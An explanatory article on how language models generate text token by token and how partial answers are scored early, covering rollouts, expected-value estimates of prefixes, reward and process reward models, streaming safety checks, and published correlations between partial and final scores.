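# Judging unfinished AI outputs when a good answer can start badly

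## How answers are written piece by piece, and why they are judged early

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes an answer in small pieces, from left to right. The basic procedure cannot delete a piece once it is written, so the model can correct a mistake only by adding more text. Companies and researchers often score or stop an answer when only its opening has been written. The opening can be a poor guide to the whole answer, because a model may add up a bill wrongly and correct it one sentence later, or get everything right until the last line. The part of an answer written so far is its *prefix*, and the text that completes it is the *continuation*.

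### One token at a time

The pieces are *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A model's vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers outside computer science. The model takes in the user's question and the answer so far, then computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer, or the text reaches a length limit.

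The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, derives this from the chain rule of probability:

Pr(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₀) · Pr(x₁ | x₀) · … · Pr(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so a different early token changes every later probability.

Greedy picking always takes the most probable token, which according to Barolo produces dull and repetitive text. Most systems instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*, and adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. The lower the temperature, the more the draw favours the most probable tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities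 of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1 they stay as they are. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%.

### Why the same prefix can end in different ways

Sampling is most of the explanation. The model will sometimes pick a token that had only a 10% chance, and it then builds the rest of the answer on that token.

A model can still give different answers to the same prompt when the randomness is turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which engineers gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".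 The differences came from rounding. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. This slightly changes the rounded results, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the engineers switched to arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so the choice at that token did little harm, but other splits matter more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different reasoning and change the model's accuracy.

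In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) named the consequential splits *forking tokens* and gave a procedure for finding them. At each token of one answer from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they swapped in every alternative the model had rated as reasonably probable, let the model finish the text many times, and counted the final answers. Their simplest example is a question about the British head of state. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. In one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the likeliest outcome until token 34, where the outcomes shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of the forks they found were at punctuation marks, where few readers would look for a turning point.

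*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example of this from school mathematics. A small Llama model had written "There are 4 friends", and its top choice for the next token was a comma. The solution that followed left out the child whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened the model's tendency to favour common tokens, it chose "invited" instead, and the solution included that child and reached the correct answer. The unmodified model had already ranked "invited" second or third. The paper offers this only as an illustration, but it shows how little a prefix can contain to distinguish a good ending from a bad one.

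One finished answer is therefore weak evidence about its opening. A better method is to stop at the prefix and have the model complete it many times. Each completion is called a *rollout*. If 83 of 100 rollouts reach the right answer, that result is much stronger evidence about the prefix than any single rollout. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about a model's reasoning. The model defines a distribution of possible reasoning texts, so a researcher who studies only one sample can misjudge the effect of a given sentence.

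### Reasoning text, refusals and reward models

Many current models work through a problem in *reasoning text*, which the user may or may not see, before writing the answer. Barolo traces the practice to the discovery that models did better on multi-step problems when their prompts included worked steps; developers later trained models to produce such steps unprompted, by rewarding correct final answers. Reasoning text is messier than the answer that follows, and bad starts are common in it but rarer in the answer. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes how a model may assume a wrong value for a variable, run into an inconsistency, and backtrack to derive the solution again, while the final response tends to be fluent and unified.

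A *refusal* is an answer in which the model declines the request. The model samples its tokens like any others, so a refusal can begin anywhere, including after a first sentence that sounded willing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, distinguishes these refusals from another event with the same name, in which a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable) cuts the answer off while it is being sent to the user. The difference matters for judging openings because readers can see how the answer ended if the model itself refused, but can't know how it would have ended if the classifier cut it off.

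A *reward model* is a second network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score estimating how much people would like the answer. Human annotators compare answers to the same question, and developers train the reward model to reproduce those preferences, then use its scores to train the language model. Developers usually train the reward model using only its score at the last token of each answer, so it judges unfinished answers poorly. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a standard reward model on top of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had it choose the better of two answers. It agreed with the recorded preference 90.3% of the time on whole answers but 52.0% of the time on first halves, which is close to chance.

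A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution as well as the final result. It has so far been used mainly in mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps that a reader can check.

### Three reasons not to wait

The first reason to judge answers early is to save computation. A common way to get a better answer is to generate many candidates and keep the best, but most of that work goes into candidates that nobody will use. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, note that matching the strongest trained models this way can take between 1,000 and 60,000 candidates. Even with only 16 candidates of 200 tokens each, writing them all out takes 3,200 tokens. Stopping each one after 32 tokens, scoring the openings and finishing only the best four takes 1,184. In tests on mathematics problems, Cheshmi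 and colleagues cut computation by a factor of between 1.4 and 9 without losing accuracy.

Early scores can also steer a search. In beam search, as Cheshmi and colleagues use it, the program holds a fixed number of partial solutions. A process reward model scores each one after every step, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones and grows several new branches from each. The scores therefore determine which solutions get written, as well as saving money. If the scorer marks down a partial solution for a slip that the model would have caught two steps later, and the search drops it, the corrected version is never written.

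The third reason to judge answers early is to prevent harm. Most chat products *stream* their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so that users don't have to wait for a long answer to finish. If a safety check needs the complete text, the provider can either hold the answer back until the check is done, which makes users wait, or show it at once and accept what *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls an "exposure window", in which a user may already have read something unsafe. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* warns that partial completions "may be more difficult to evaluate", and the moderation scores that OpenAI offers alongside an answer arrive only after the full text is available.

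Some providers therefore check the text while the model is still writing it. An easy way to do this is to take a checker trained on complete answers and give it fragments as if they were complete. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a checker tends to stop harmful answers late, because it is better at judging fuller text.

A mistake does much more harm in some of these uses than in others. Dropping one good candidate out of 16 usually does little harm, since a similar one may well survive. In a chat, the user is waiting for one answer, so a *wrongful stop*, which cuts off an answer that would have ended acceptably, deprives them of the whole answer. Stopping a bad answer too late is also harmful in a chat, because the user has already read the text.

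### Four short answers

The following answers are invented. The first three start badly, or seem to, and end well.

- A user asks what three tickets at £14 cost with a £5 booking fee. "Three tickets at £14 come to £32, and the fee makes it £37. Wait, 3 × 14 is 42, not 32. The total is £47."
- A member of an online book club asks who did it in this month's detective novel. The club has told its chatbot to give away no endings. "Of course! The culprit turns out to be someone you meet in chapter two, and the name is... no, I should leave that for you to find out. I can go over the clues so far, if you like."
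- A user asks for the capital of Australia. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra."
- A user asks how many minutes there are in two hours and 45 minutes. "An hour has 60 minutes, so two hours make 120. Adding the other 45 gives 175."

The last total should be 165. Every statement before it is correct, so the first sentence contains no error that would justify a low score from a process reward model.

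The three starts are bad in different ways. The ticket answer first gives the wrong price, £37, which would mislead anyone who stopped reading there. The book-club answer contains no error, but it seems about to reveal the name, and if the model had done so, a later apology couldn't have undone the spoiler. "I'm not sure, but" only sounds weak, yet a judge that has learned to prefer confident answers might reject it before the model writes the correct word.

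Real answers can mix these patterns. Nikulkov tested reward models on a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, with a mistake in seventh place: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The 10 should be an 8, but the numbers after it are correct. Nikulkov had trained one reward model to give meaningful scores at every token, and its score dropped sharply at the 10 and then climbed part of the way back. That seems fair for a list with nine correct entries out of ten, though a user who needed the seventh number would disagree.

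### What the text already is, and what it is likely to become

A prefix can be judged on what it already contains, such as a false sum, a spoiler or a dangerous instruction, or on what it is likely to become. The first judgment requires only the text and a standard to judge it by, but the second depends on words that have not been written yet. Kavumba and colleagues make this distinction for safety checks. *Boundary detection* looks for the first point at which the text is already unacceptable, while *forecasting* estimates from the prefix how the finished answer will turn out. Similarly, Nikulkov says of reward models that a score which predicts the final outcome does not measure the quality of the prefix itself.

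Mixing the two up leads to wrong labels. If a developer labels every prefix of a harmful answer as harmful because of how the answer ended, openings as bland as "I", "The" and "This" are labeled harmful too, as Kavumba and colleagues observe. The word "The" is not harmful, and it barely predicts harm, since most answers that begin with it end harmlessly.

A forecast also needs to specify which model will write the rest of the answer. If the ticket answer is cut off after "£37.", the total at that point is wrong whichever model continues, but the final total depends on the model. One that often rechecks its sums may correct the mistake in most rollouts, while another may nearly always pick the end-of-answer token next and leave the user with £37.

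## Quality so far and expected final quality

Suppose a model has written two openings for the same problem. Prefix A contains an error, which the model later corrects 70% of the time. Prefix B reads well and contains no error yet, but it follows a method that works only 40% of the time. A finished answer scores 0.9 if it succeeds and 0.1 if it fails. Someone who grades the openings as they stand will prefer B, although the expected final score is 0.66 for A and 0.42 for B.

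That grade for the text as it stands is the *quality so far*. The *expected final quality*, written V, is the average score of the finished answer over all the ways the model might continue:

V(prefix) = E[final score | prompt, prefix]

E stands for an average weighted by probability. For the two openings it gives:

V(A) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

V(B) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, V is the probability of a right answer, as *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out.

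### Estimating V from rollouts

Nobody can list every continuation, so researchers estimate V as the average score of M rollouts:

estimated V = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_M) / M

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats a prefix's chance of success as a hidden quantity and a limited number of continuations as only partial evidence of it. With four continuations each from A and B, whose true values are 0.24 apart, the estimates tie or come out in the wrong order 29% of the time. With 16 each, this still happens in about one in 20 comparisons.

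Sixteen rollouts require writing 16 complete answers, which doesn't help if the aim was to save computation. Developers therefore often train a model to predict V directly from the prefix. A substitute that takes less computation is the probability that the language model gave to the tokens in the prefix. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to use extra computation on an answer, points out that this probability doesn't directly measure how good the result will be. A model can give high probability to the tokens of a bad method.

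### Today's value is the average of tomorrow's

V changes as the model writes, but the changes follow a rule. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) derives it by splitting the possible continuations according to their first token:

V(prefix) = sum over next tokens of Pr(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

If the next token is the one that ends the answer, its value is the score of the answer as it stands.

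Suppose that just after the error in A, the model writes "Wait" 60% of the time and, when it does, corrects the error 95% of the time. V rises to 0.86 if the model writes "Wait". After any other token, the chance of a correction falls to 32.5% and V falls to 0.36. The weighted average of these two values, 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.36, is 0.66, which was V's value before the token.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. Likewise, nobody who knows V can predict whether it will go up or down on average. If a judge's scores tend to rise as answers get longer, its early scores were too low.

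This holds only as an average over all continuations. If we look only at answers that ended well, V usually rises along the way, because we chose those answers by their outcome. Nikulkov found a similar pattern in a reward model trained to predict its own final scores, which started too low on answers that people preferred and too high on answers that they rejected. Even a perfect forecaster would show some of this, so a better test is whether the forecast errors are related to the forecasts. For the true V they are not, but Nikulkov found that the model's errors were. When the early score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the model's scores were only approximately a martingale.

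The same mathematics shows how much error judging early adds. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) studies how much of an answer one needs to see to estimate whether it is reliable. It proves that the extra squared error from stopping early equals the expected sum of the squared changes in V still to come, so unread tokens add to the error only if they would change V. A hundred tokens of filler might add none. At the end of prefix A, the expected squared error of V as a forecast is 0.134, and reading the next token, "Wait" or something else, reduces it by 0.060, or 45%.

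In practice, nobody knows how large the remaining changes will be. Zhu and colleagues score each token using the model's raw outputs and stop when no new token has entered the highest scores for a while. They argue that later updates are then likely to be small. That seems reasonable for the short question-answering tasks they tested, but a stretch without new high scores doesn't guarantee that later updates will be small. The trivia answer described earlier showed no sign of trouble until it changed abruptly at token 34.

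### The same prefix with another model

Now suppose a different model continues prefix A and corrects the error only 20% of the time. V(A) becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, even though the prefix is the same. V therefore depends on both the prefix and the model that continues it. If B's method still works 40% of the time for the new model, A has the higher V whenever that model corrects the error more than 40% of the time. B's success rate needs checking too, since a model that is bad at noticing its errors may be better or worse at B's method.

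A scorer trained to predict V therefore learns how the model that generated its training answers tends to continue them. V also depends on the sampling settings and the length limit. If an answer must end within ten tokens, for example, there may be no room for a correction.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, regard this dependence as a flaw. In their example, one prefix leads half the time to an answer worth 6 and half the time to an answer worth −6. Another prefix always leads to an answer worth 4. The expected values are 0 and 4, so a search guided by V drops the only prefix that can reach 6. They also argue that guidance is meant to improve on the model, so it makes little sense for the guide to depend on how the model already behaves. They would instead score each prefix by its best possible completion, so the first would score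 6 and the second 4.

The best-completion score has the opposite problem. It gives A and B the same 0.9, and it would still give A 0.9 if the model corrected the error only once in a thousand attempts. Almost any opening has some continuation that admits the mistake and then answers perfectly, so the score can provide very little information about the opening.

The right score depends on what the system does next. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* identifies V as the best possible score when a system commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. If the system instead collects several completions and chooses among them, the value of each new one depends on those it already has. For example, if a perfect judge keeps the better of two completions of the prefix that ends at 6 or −6, the average result is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−6) = 3. With three completions, the average is 4.5, and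 the risky prefix overtakes the safe one.

In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Rashid and colleagues got an average reward of 2.05 with their best-completion scorer and 1.15 with an earlier method based on expected values. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the choice of target, because the two scorers also differed in design and training.

Some prefixes will fail whichever model continues them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* calls a check *sound* for rejection if every possible completion of a prefix that fails the check will also fail. Once the book-club chatbot has written the culprit's name, every completion will contain it, so a check for the name is sound. A check for arithmetic errors is not sound, because the model may still correct them. According to the survey, learned scores generally don't provide this guarantee.

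### The most that any early score can achieve

Researchers often test an early judge by correlating its scores with the final scores. A low correlation may result from the task rather than from a bad judge.

The final score equals V plus a surprise, the part that depends on what the model happens to write next. After every prefix the surprise averages zero, so it has no correlation with anything that a judge could compute from the prefix. For any prefix score g, this gives:

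corr(g, final score) = corr(g, V) × sd(V) / sd(final score)

Here sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. No correlation exceeds 1, so no prefix score can have a correlation with the final score above sd(V)/sd(final score). Statisticians call this limit the correlation ratio. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) derives the general result that this ratio is the highest correlation any function of the observed data can have with an outcome.

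In a test set where half of the prefixes are like A and half are like B, V is 0.66 or 0.42, so its standard deviation is 0.12. The final scores are 0.9 or 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A judge that knew V exactly would reach a correlation of only 0.30 with the final scores.

Such a judge could still be useful. If it always picks A over B, it is right 42% of the time and wrong 12%, and the rest are ties. Excluding ties, it is right 78% of the time. But suppose the scores stay the same and the other model writes the endings, so that A now succeeds 20% of the time and B still succeeds 40%. The correlation becomes −0.22, and using the judge is worse than having no judge.

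A low correlation can still mean the judge is poor. If the limit is 0.30, a judge that reaches 0.15 has achieved only half the possible correlation. Finding this out requires estimating the limit from rollouts, and it is easy to overestimate because noise in the estimates makes V look more spread out than it is. With ten rollouts per prefix in this example, the noise doubles the apparent variance of V, and the limit appears to be 0.43 unless the researcher subtracts the noise variance.

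The limit can only rise as the model writes more, and it reaches 1 when the answer is finished. It is also higher when the test set mixes easy and hard questions, because a judge can then do well by recognising the hard ones. But a search involves choosing between openings for the same question, and recognising hard questions doesn't help with that.

### Requiring every prefix of a better answer to score higher

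Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, propose a stricter standard for partial scores. A reward model has *score consistency* if every prefix of a better answer scores at least as high as the equally long prefix of a worse one. If r is the score and y¹ and y² are two answers to the same prompt, then:

r(y¹) ≥ r(y²) implies r(first t tokens of y¹) ≥ r(first t tokens of y²), for every t

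They pad the shorter answer so that the lengths match. "Better" here means better according to the reward model itself.

This property is appealing because of a theorem about guided search, in which a program builds an answer by repeatedly adding the piece that scores highest. By this theorem, if the reward model has score consistency and some answer scores highest of all, the search can find that answer, whether it adds single tokens, chunks or sentences. The proof is that every prefix of the best answer scores at least as high as any other prefix of the same length, so at each step no other choice scores higher than the next piece of that answer.

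The premise is much stronger than it looks. It allows one prefix to score strictly higher than another of the same length only if every possible completion of the first beats every possible completion of the second. Suppose instead that p and q are equally long prefixes, and that p has one completion that is better than some completion of q and another that is worse. Since p's better completion beats q's, p must score at least as high as q. Since q's completion beats p's worse one, q must score at least as high as p, so the two must tie.

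Very few pairs of openings meet that condition. A and B each have a good ending that beats the other's bad one, so they must tie, even though their values under V differ by 0.24. A reward model that gave every unfinished answer the same score would satisfy the definition but be useless for search.

The ties also leave a gap in the theorem. Suppose p can end at 10 or at 0, and q always ends at 5. Consistency forces a tie, so the program may pick q, and then it can't reach 10. The proof assumes the best answer's next token is the only top-scoring one, but the definition guarantees only that no other token scores higher.

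Xie and colleagues measured how far existing reward models are from the standard. They took pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset that records which answer people preferred, cut both answers to the same length, and counted how often the reward model scored the preferred answer's opening higher. The model did so for 57% of pairs when the answers were cut to 5 tokens and 60% when they were cut to 50. They take the gap from 100% as a sign that search guided by these models is short-sighted.

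Some of that gap must come from the task. Even a judge that knew V exactly would get only 78% of the untied comparisons between A and B right, and five tokens are often too few to tell two answers apart. The count also requires a strictly higher score, so any judge fails when two answers open with the same five tokens.

A second measurement compared the reward models' scores with preferences between the openings themselves. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, stood in for people. They were told that the answers might be incomplete and asked to choose the better one. They chose the opening of the preferred answer in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. The reward models agreed with the two language models more than 65% of the time at every length, so their scores matched these judgments of the openings more closely than they matched the preferences between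 full answers.

Xie and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistency could make a reward model worse at interpreting meaning. A simpler reading is that the two standards measure different things. The stand-ins were judging quality so far, while score consistency rates an opening by how the full answer turned out. It is not known whether people would have made the same choices as the stand-ins.

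Their remedy, SP-PRM, is designed to satisfy both. It cuts pairs of answers at random lengths and trains a reward model to score the better answer's opening higher. It keeps a pair only if a second reward model, trained on whole answers, also scores that opening higher. It then gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap between the second model's scores. A gap of 2 gets nearly twice the weight of a gap close to zero, so very short openings, where the gaps are usually small, count for less.

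The filter can remove recoveries, the cases in which an answer starts badly but ends well. Without the filter, training on cut pairs would not produce the ties that the definition requires. Rashid and colleagues show that such training makes a prefix's score depend on how often the answers that begin with it win in the training data. That would work well for A and B, because A wins 78% of the untied comparisons and so would score higher, as it does under V. But if a second model rates B higher because B reads better, the filter removes every pair in which A won and keeps every pair in which B won. The trained model then learns that B is always better.

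The filter nevertheless helped in the experiments. GPT-4 compared a small Llama model's guided answers with its unguided ones. When the search added one token at a time, the guided answers won or tied 57% of the time with the full method and 46% without the second model. Without the second model, a recipe for scrambled eggs ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." An ordinary reward model reached 56% in the same test, so the full method added little there. In a search that added 30 tokens at a time, the full method raised the rate from 68% to 74%.

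Agreement with score consistency rose only to about 65% at 50 tokens. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the 30-token search rose from 65.5% to 68% with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Xie and colleagues did not test models that reason at length. Text from those models contains many more of the recoveries that the filter would discard.

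## How well scores of partial answers predict final scores

Published correlations between the score of an opening and the score of the finished answer range from almost zero to 0.97. The researchers cut answers at different points and compared different sets of answers, and in one study they measured agreement with people's preferences instead of a correlation. These differences explain much of the apparent conflict between the results.

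### The measured correlations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, had a Llama model write five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions. They cut each answer off after 100 tokens and scored the fragment with the reward model ArmoRM. The fragments' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with ArmoRM's scores for the full answers. Some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which raises the correlation.

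Wang and colleagues then changed the openings. A stronger model wrote the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens, and a weaker model finished the answer. These answers scored higher than those the weaker model wrote alone. This is better evidence that openings affect endings than a correlation is, but the weaker model also sampled at a lower temperature (0.6 instead of 0.8), which may explain part of the gain.

In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) scored answers of up to 128 tokens after every 32 tokens. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpful and harmless answers, partial scores had a correlation of 0.51 with final scores after the first block and 0.97 after the third, when at most 32 tokens remained. The scorer in this test was a small general-purpose model trained on people's preferences, though they call it a process reward model.

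A program that chooses among candidate answers compares only answers to the same prompt. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) therefore computed the correlation between partial and final scores separately for each of 100 prompts, and found that the two tended to rise together. In their main example, a model wrote 1,000 answers to a request for help stealing from a bank account. One answer opened with a refusal, and scored 2.92 when cut off and 8.19 at the end. Another began to comply, and scored −1.88 when cut off and −0.50 at the end. Partial answers to this request are easy to judge because the first few words usually show whether the model is refusing.

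Ordinary questions can be harder. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence and found large swings. In an answer explaining statistical variance, the score fell by 6.13 at the sentence leading into a formula, and rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the answer began to define the symbols. Qiu and colleagues think the answer introduced the formula too abruptly. The score may instead have fallen simply because an answer that stops just before its formula is a bad answer. But unfinished text doesn't always lower the score, which rose by 3.05 in another answer at the single word "Example:".

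Qiu and colleagues also took a set of answers to one prompt, scored the first third of each, and found "barely any correlation" between those scores and the final ones. They concluded that the assumption behind Sun and colleagues' method does not hold. One prompt is too little evidence for such a general conclusion, but it shows that the method can fail.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, used the same reward model as that one-prompt test and found that partial scores correlated strongly with final scores when the text was cut at suitable points. A language model's uncertainty is usually low within a phrase and higher at the start of the next one, so they cut just before any token where it passed a threshold. This left each fragment more or less complete in meaning. The scores of these fragments predicted the final score much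 better than those of fixed-length fragments. Qiu and colleagues tried the same kind of cut on their one prompt, and it helped only slightly.

Li and colleagues suggest that an ordinary reward model, applied at such points, approximates V, the expected final score. But they also found that longer prefixes score higher on average, and their search requires a higher score as the text grows. V is a martingale, so its average does not rise with length. The reward model's score therefore looks more like a measure of the quality of the text so far.

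### What a score achieves without any foresight

Suppose that an answer consists of equal parts, and that each part adds an independent amount to the final score. After a fraction f of the parts, the variance of the partial score is f times the variance of the total. The covariance between the two is also f times the variance of the total, because the partial score is contained in the total and the remaining parts are unrelated to it. Therefore:

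corr(partial score, final score) = f / √f = √f

In this model, the correlation between the partial score and the total is 0.50 a quarter of the way through, 0.58 at a third, 0.71 at halfway and 0.87 at three-quarters. The two correlate only because the partial score is part of the total, and it contains no information about the unwritten parts. It is still the best possible forecast, since nothing in the prefix helps predict what comes later.

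Quamar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 after the first of four blocks, almost exactly what this model predicts. Their correlation after the third block was 0.97, above the model's 0.87, but any answer that ended within 96 tokens would have had identical partial and final scores, which raises the correlation. Another of their measurements suggests that the first-block score is, if anything, a worse predictor than it looks. When they sampled many candidates for each block, the variance of the scores was nearly 46% lower in the second block than in the first, and more than 75% lower in the fourth. If all the early differences had lasted to the end, the first-block correlation would have been nearer 0.7, so some of them probably disappeared.

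How Wang and colleagues' 0.81 compares with a score that has no foresight depends on the length of the full answer. Such a score would reach 0.81 if 100 tokens made up about two-thirds of the answer, but only 0.50 if the answer ran to 400 tokens. Qiu and colleagues' near-zero result is well below the 0.58 predicted for a score with no foresight when one-third of the answer is written. Unless that prompt was unusual, the reward model was failing to measure even the part already written.

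### How often the order is right

A program that rejects weak candidates needs the order of the scores more than their values. If partial and final scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that the partial scores put two answers in the right order is:

P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Partial scores put 80% of pairs of answers in the same order as final scores when ρ = 0.81, and 67% when ρ = 0.51. At the halfway point, a score based only on the text so far, with no prediction of the rest, orders 75% of pairs correctly.

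Real scores need not be normally distributed, but we can check the formula against results from Quamar and colleagues, who also report Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It rose from 0.42 after the first block to 0.84 after the third, so the share of pairs in the right order rose from 71% to 92%. The formula predicts 67% and 92%.

These percentages apply to pairs drawn from the pool used to calculate the correlation. Wang and colleagues plotted answers to different prompts together, which can raise the correlation without helping anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt. If half the variance in both scores came from the prompt, a pooled correlation of 0.81 would correspond to only 0.62 among answers to the same prompt, and partial scores would rank two such answers correctly 71% of the time instead of 80%. If the prompt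 accounted for 70%, the figures would be 0.37 and 62%.

### Why the same kind of model can look no better than chance

Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models on seven base models of different sizes and read their scores at the middle token of each answer. The score was higher for the preferred answer of a pair between 48.0% and 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result and the correlation of 0.81 come from measurements that differ in several ways, so they may not conflict, although they appear to.

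| Source | What the reward model scored | Compared with | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | First 100 tokens, cut off | Its own final score | Many prompts in one plot | 0.81 |
| Quamar and colleagues | First 32 to 96 tokens, cut off | Its own final score | 50 prompts, pooling not specified | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Sun and colleagues | Opening, cut off | Its own final score | Same prompt, 100 prompts | Positive |
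| Qiu and colleagues | First third, cut off | Its own final score | One prompt | Barely any |
| Li and colleagues | Opening, cut at a natural break | Its own final score | Prompts from HH-RLHF | Strong |
| Nikulkov | Whole answer, output read at the middle token | Recorded preferences | Pairs for the same prompt | 48% to 60% right |

One difference is that the correlations compare a reward model's scores with each other, while Nikulkov compared the mid-answer output with recorded preferences, which is a harder test. If a reward model favors lists, it will reward a list in the opening and again in the finished answer, so the two scores will agree whether or not people like lists. Xie and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, fit this explanation. They did cut their answers off, and the openings' scores still matched people's preferences between the full answers only slightly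 more often than chance.

The target can't explain the whole gap, though. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model described earlier agreed with 90.3% of the preferences when scoring whole answers, but only 52.0% at the midpoint. A score with no foresight would put pairs in the same order as the final scores 75% of the time. If the model's midpoint scores had done that, they should have agreed with about 70% of the preferences, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated.

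The most likely explanation for the rest is the position at which Nikulkov read the reward model's output. Developers usually train that output only at the last token, which is normally the special token that marks the end of the answer. When software cuts an answer short and formats the fragment as a complete answer, it adds this end marker, so the reward model produces its score at the kind of position it was trained on.

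For a reward model that reads from left to right, the marker is the only difference between the two methods. Later tokens can't affect an earlier output, so a fragment without a marker gets the same score that the full answer produces at that point. If Qiu and colleagues' software left the marker out, their test was equivalent to reading the output mid-answer, which would help explain the erratic scores. Quamar and colleagues' scorer is a type of model that reads text in both directions. It has no comparable mid-answer output, so they could only score a fragment by cutting the answer off.

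### Training a reward model to predict its own final score

Nikulkov's remedy, *temporally coherent reward modeling*, leaves the structure of the reward model and its training data unchanged, and adds two penalties to its training. Write r(k) for the score at token k and r(end) for the score at the last token. For each pair of answers, training minimises:

preference loss + 0.01 × sum of (r(k) − r(end))² + 0.1 × sum of (r(k) − r(k+1))²

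The preference loss is the standard one, which is large when the rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one. The two sums run over the tokens of both answers.

The first added term, *lookahead consistency*, penalises each score for differing from the final score. The same prefix can lead to different endings, so the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of their final scores, which is V for the kind of continuations found in the training data. The second added term, *smoothness*, penalises each score for differing from the next one. By the same reasoning, the best score at each token is the average of the possible next scores, which is the martingale rule again.

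In both terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalties by moving its final scores towards its poor early scores.

The effect varied a good deal between models. The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred answer.

| Base model | Midpoint, ordinary | Midpoint, with added terms | Whole answer, ordinary | Whole answer, with added terms |
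|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The two largest models do almost as well with half an answer as with all of it. Larger models generally do better, but the 1.7B model does worse than the 0.6B one, and the 8B model does worse than the 4B one.

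A scorer can do better than 57.6% on half an answer. Nikulkov compared the method with ImplicitPRM, an earlier technique that trains a language model on preferences and scores each token by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original. With the same 1.7B base model, ImplicitPRM was right 75.3% of the time at the midpoint. But it was right on only 79.8% of whole answers, against 86.5% for Nikulkov's model, and it improved little with larger models.

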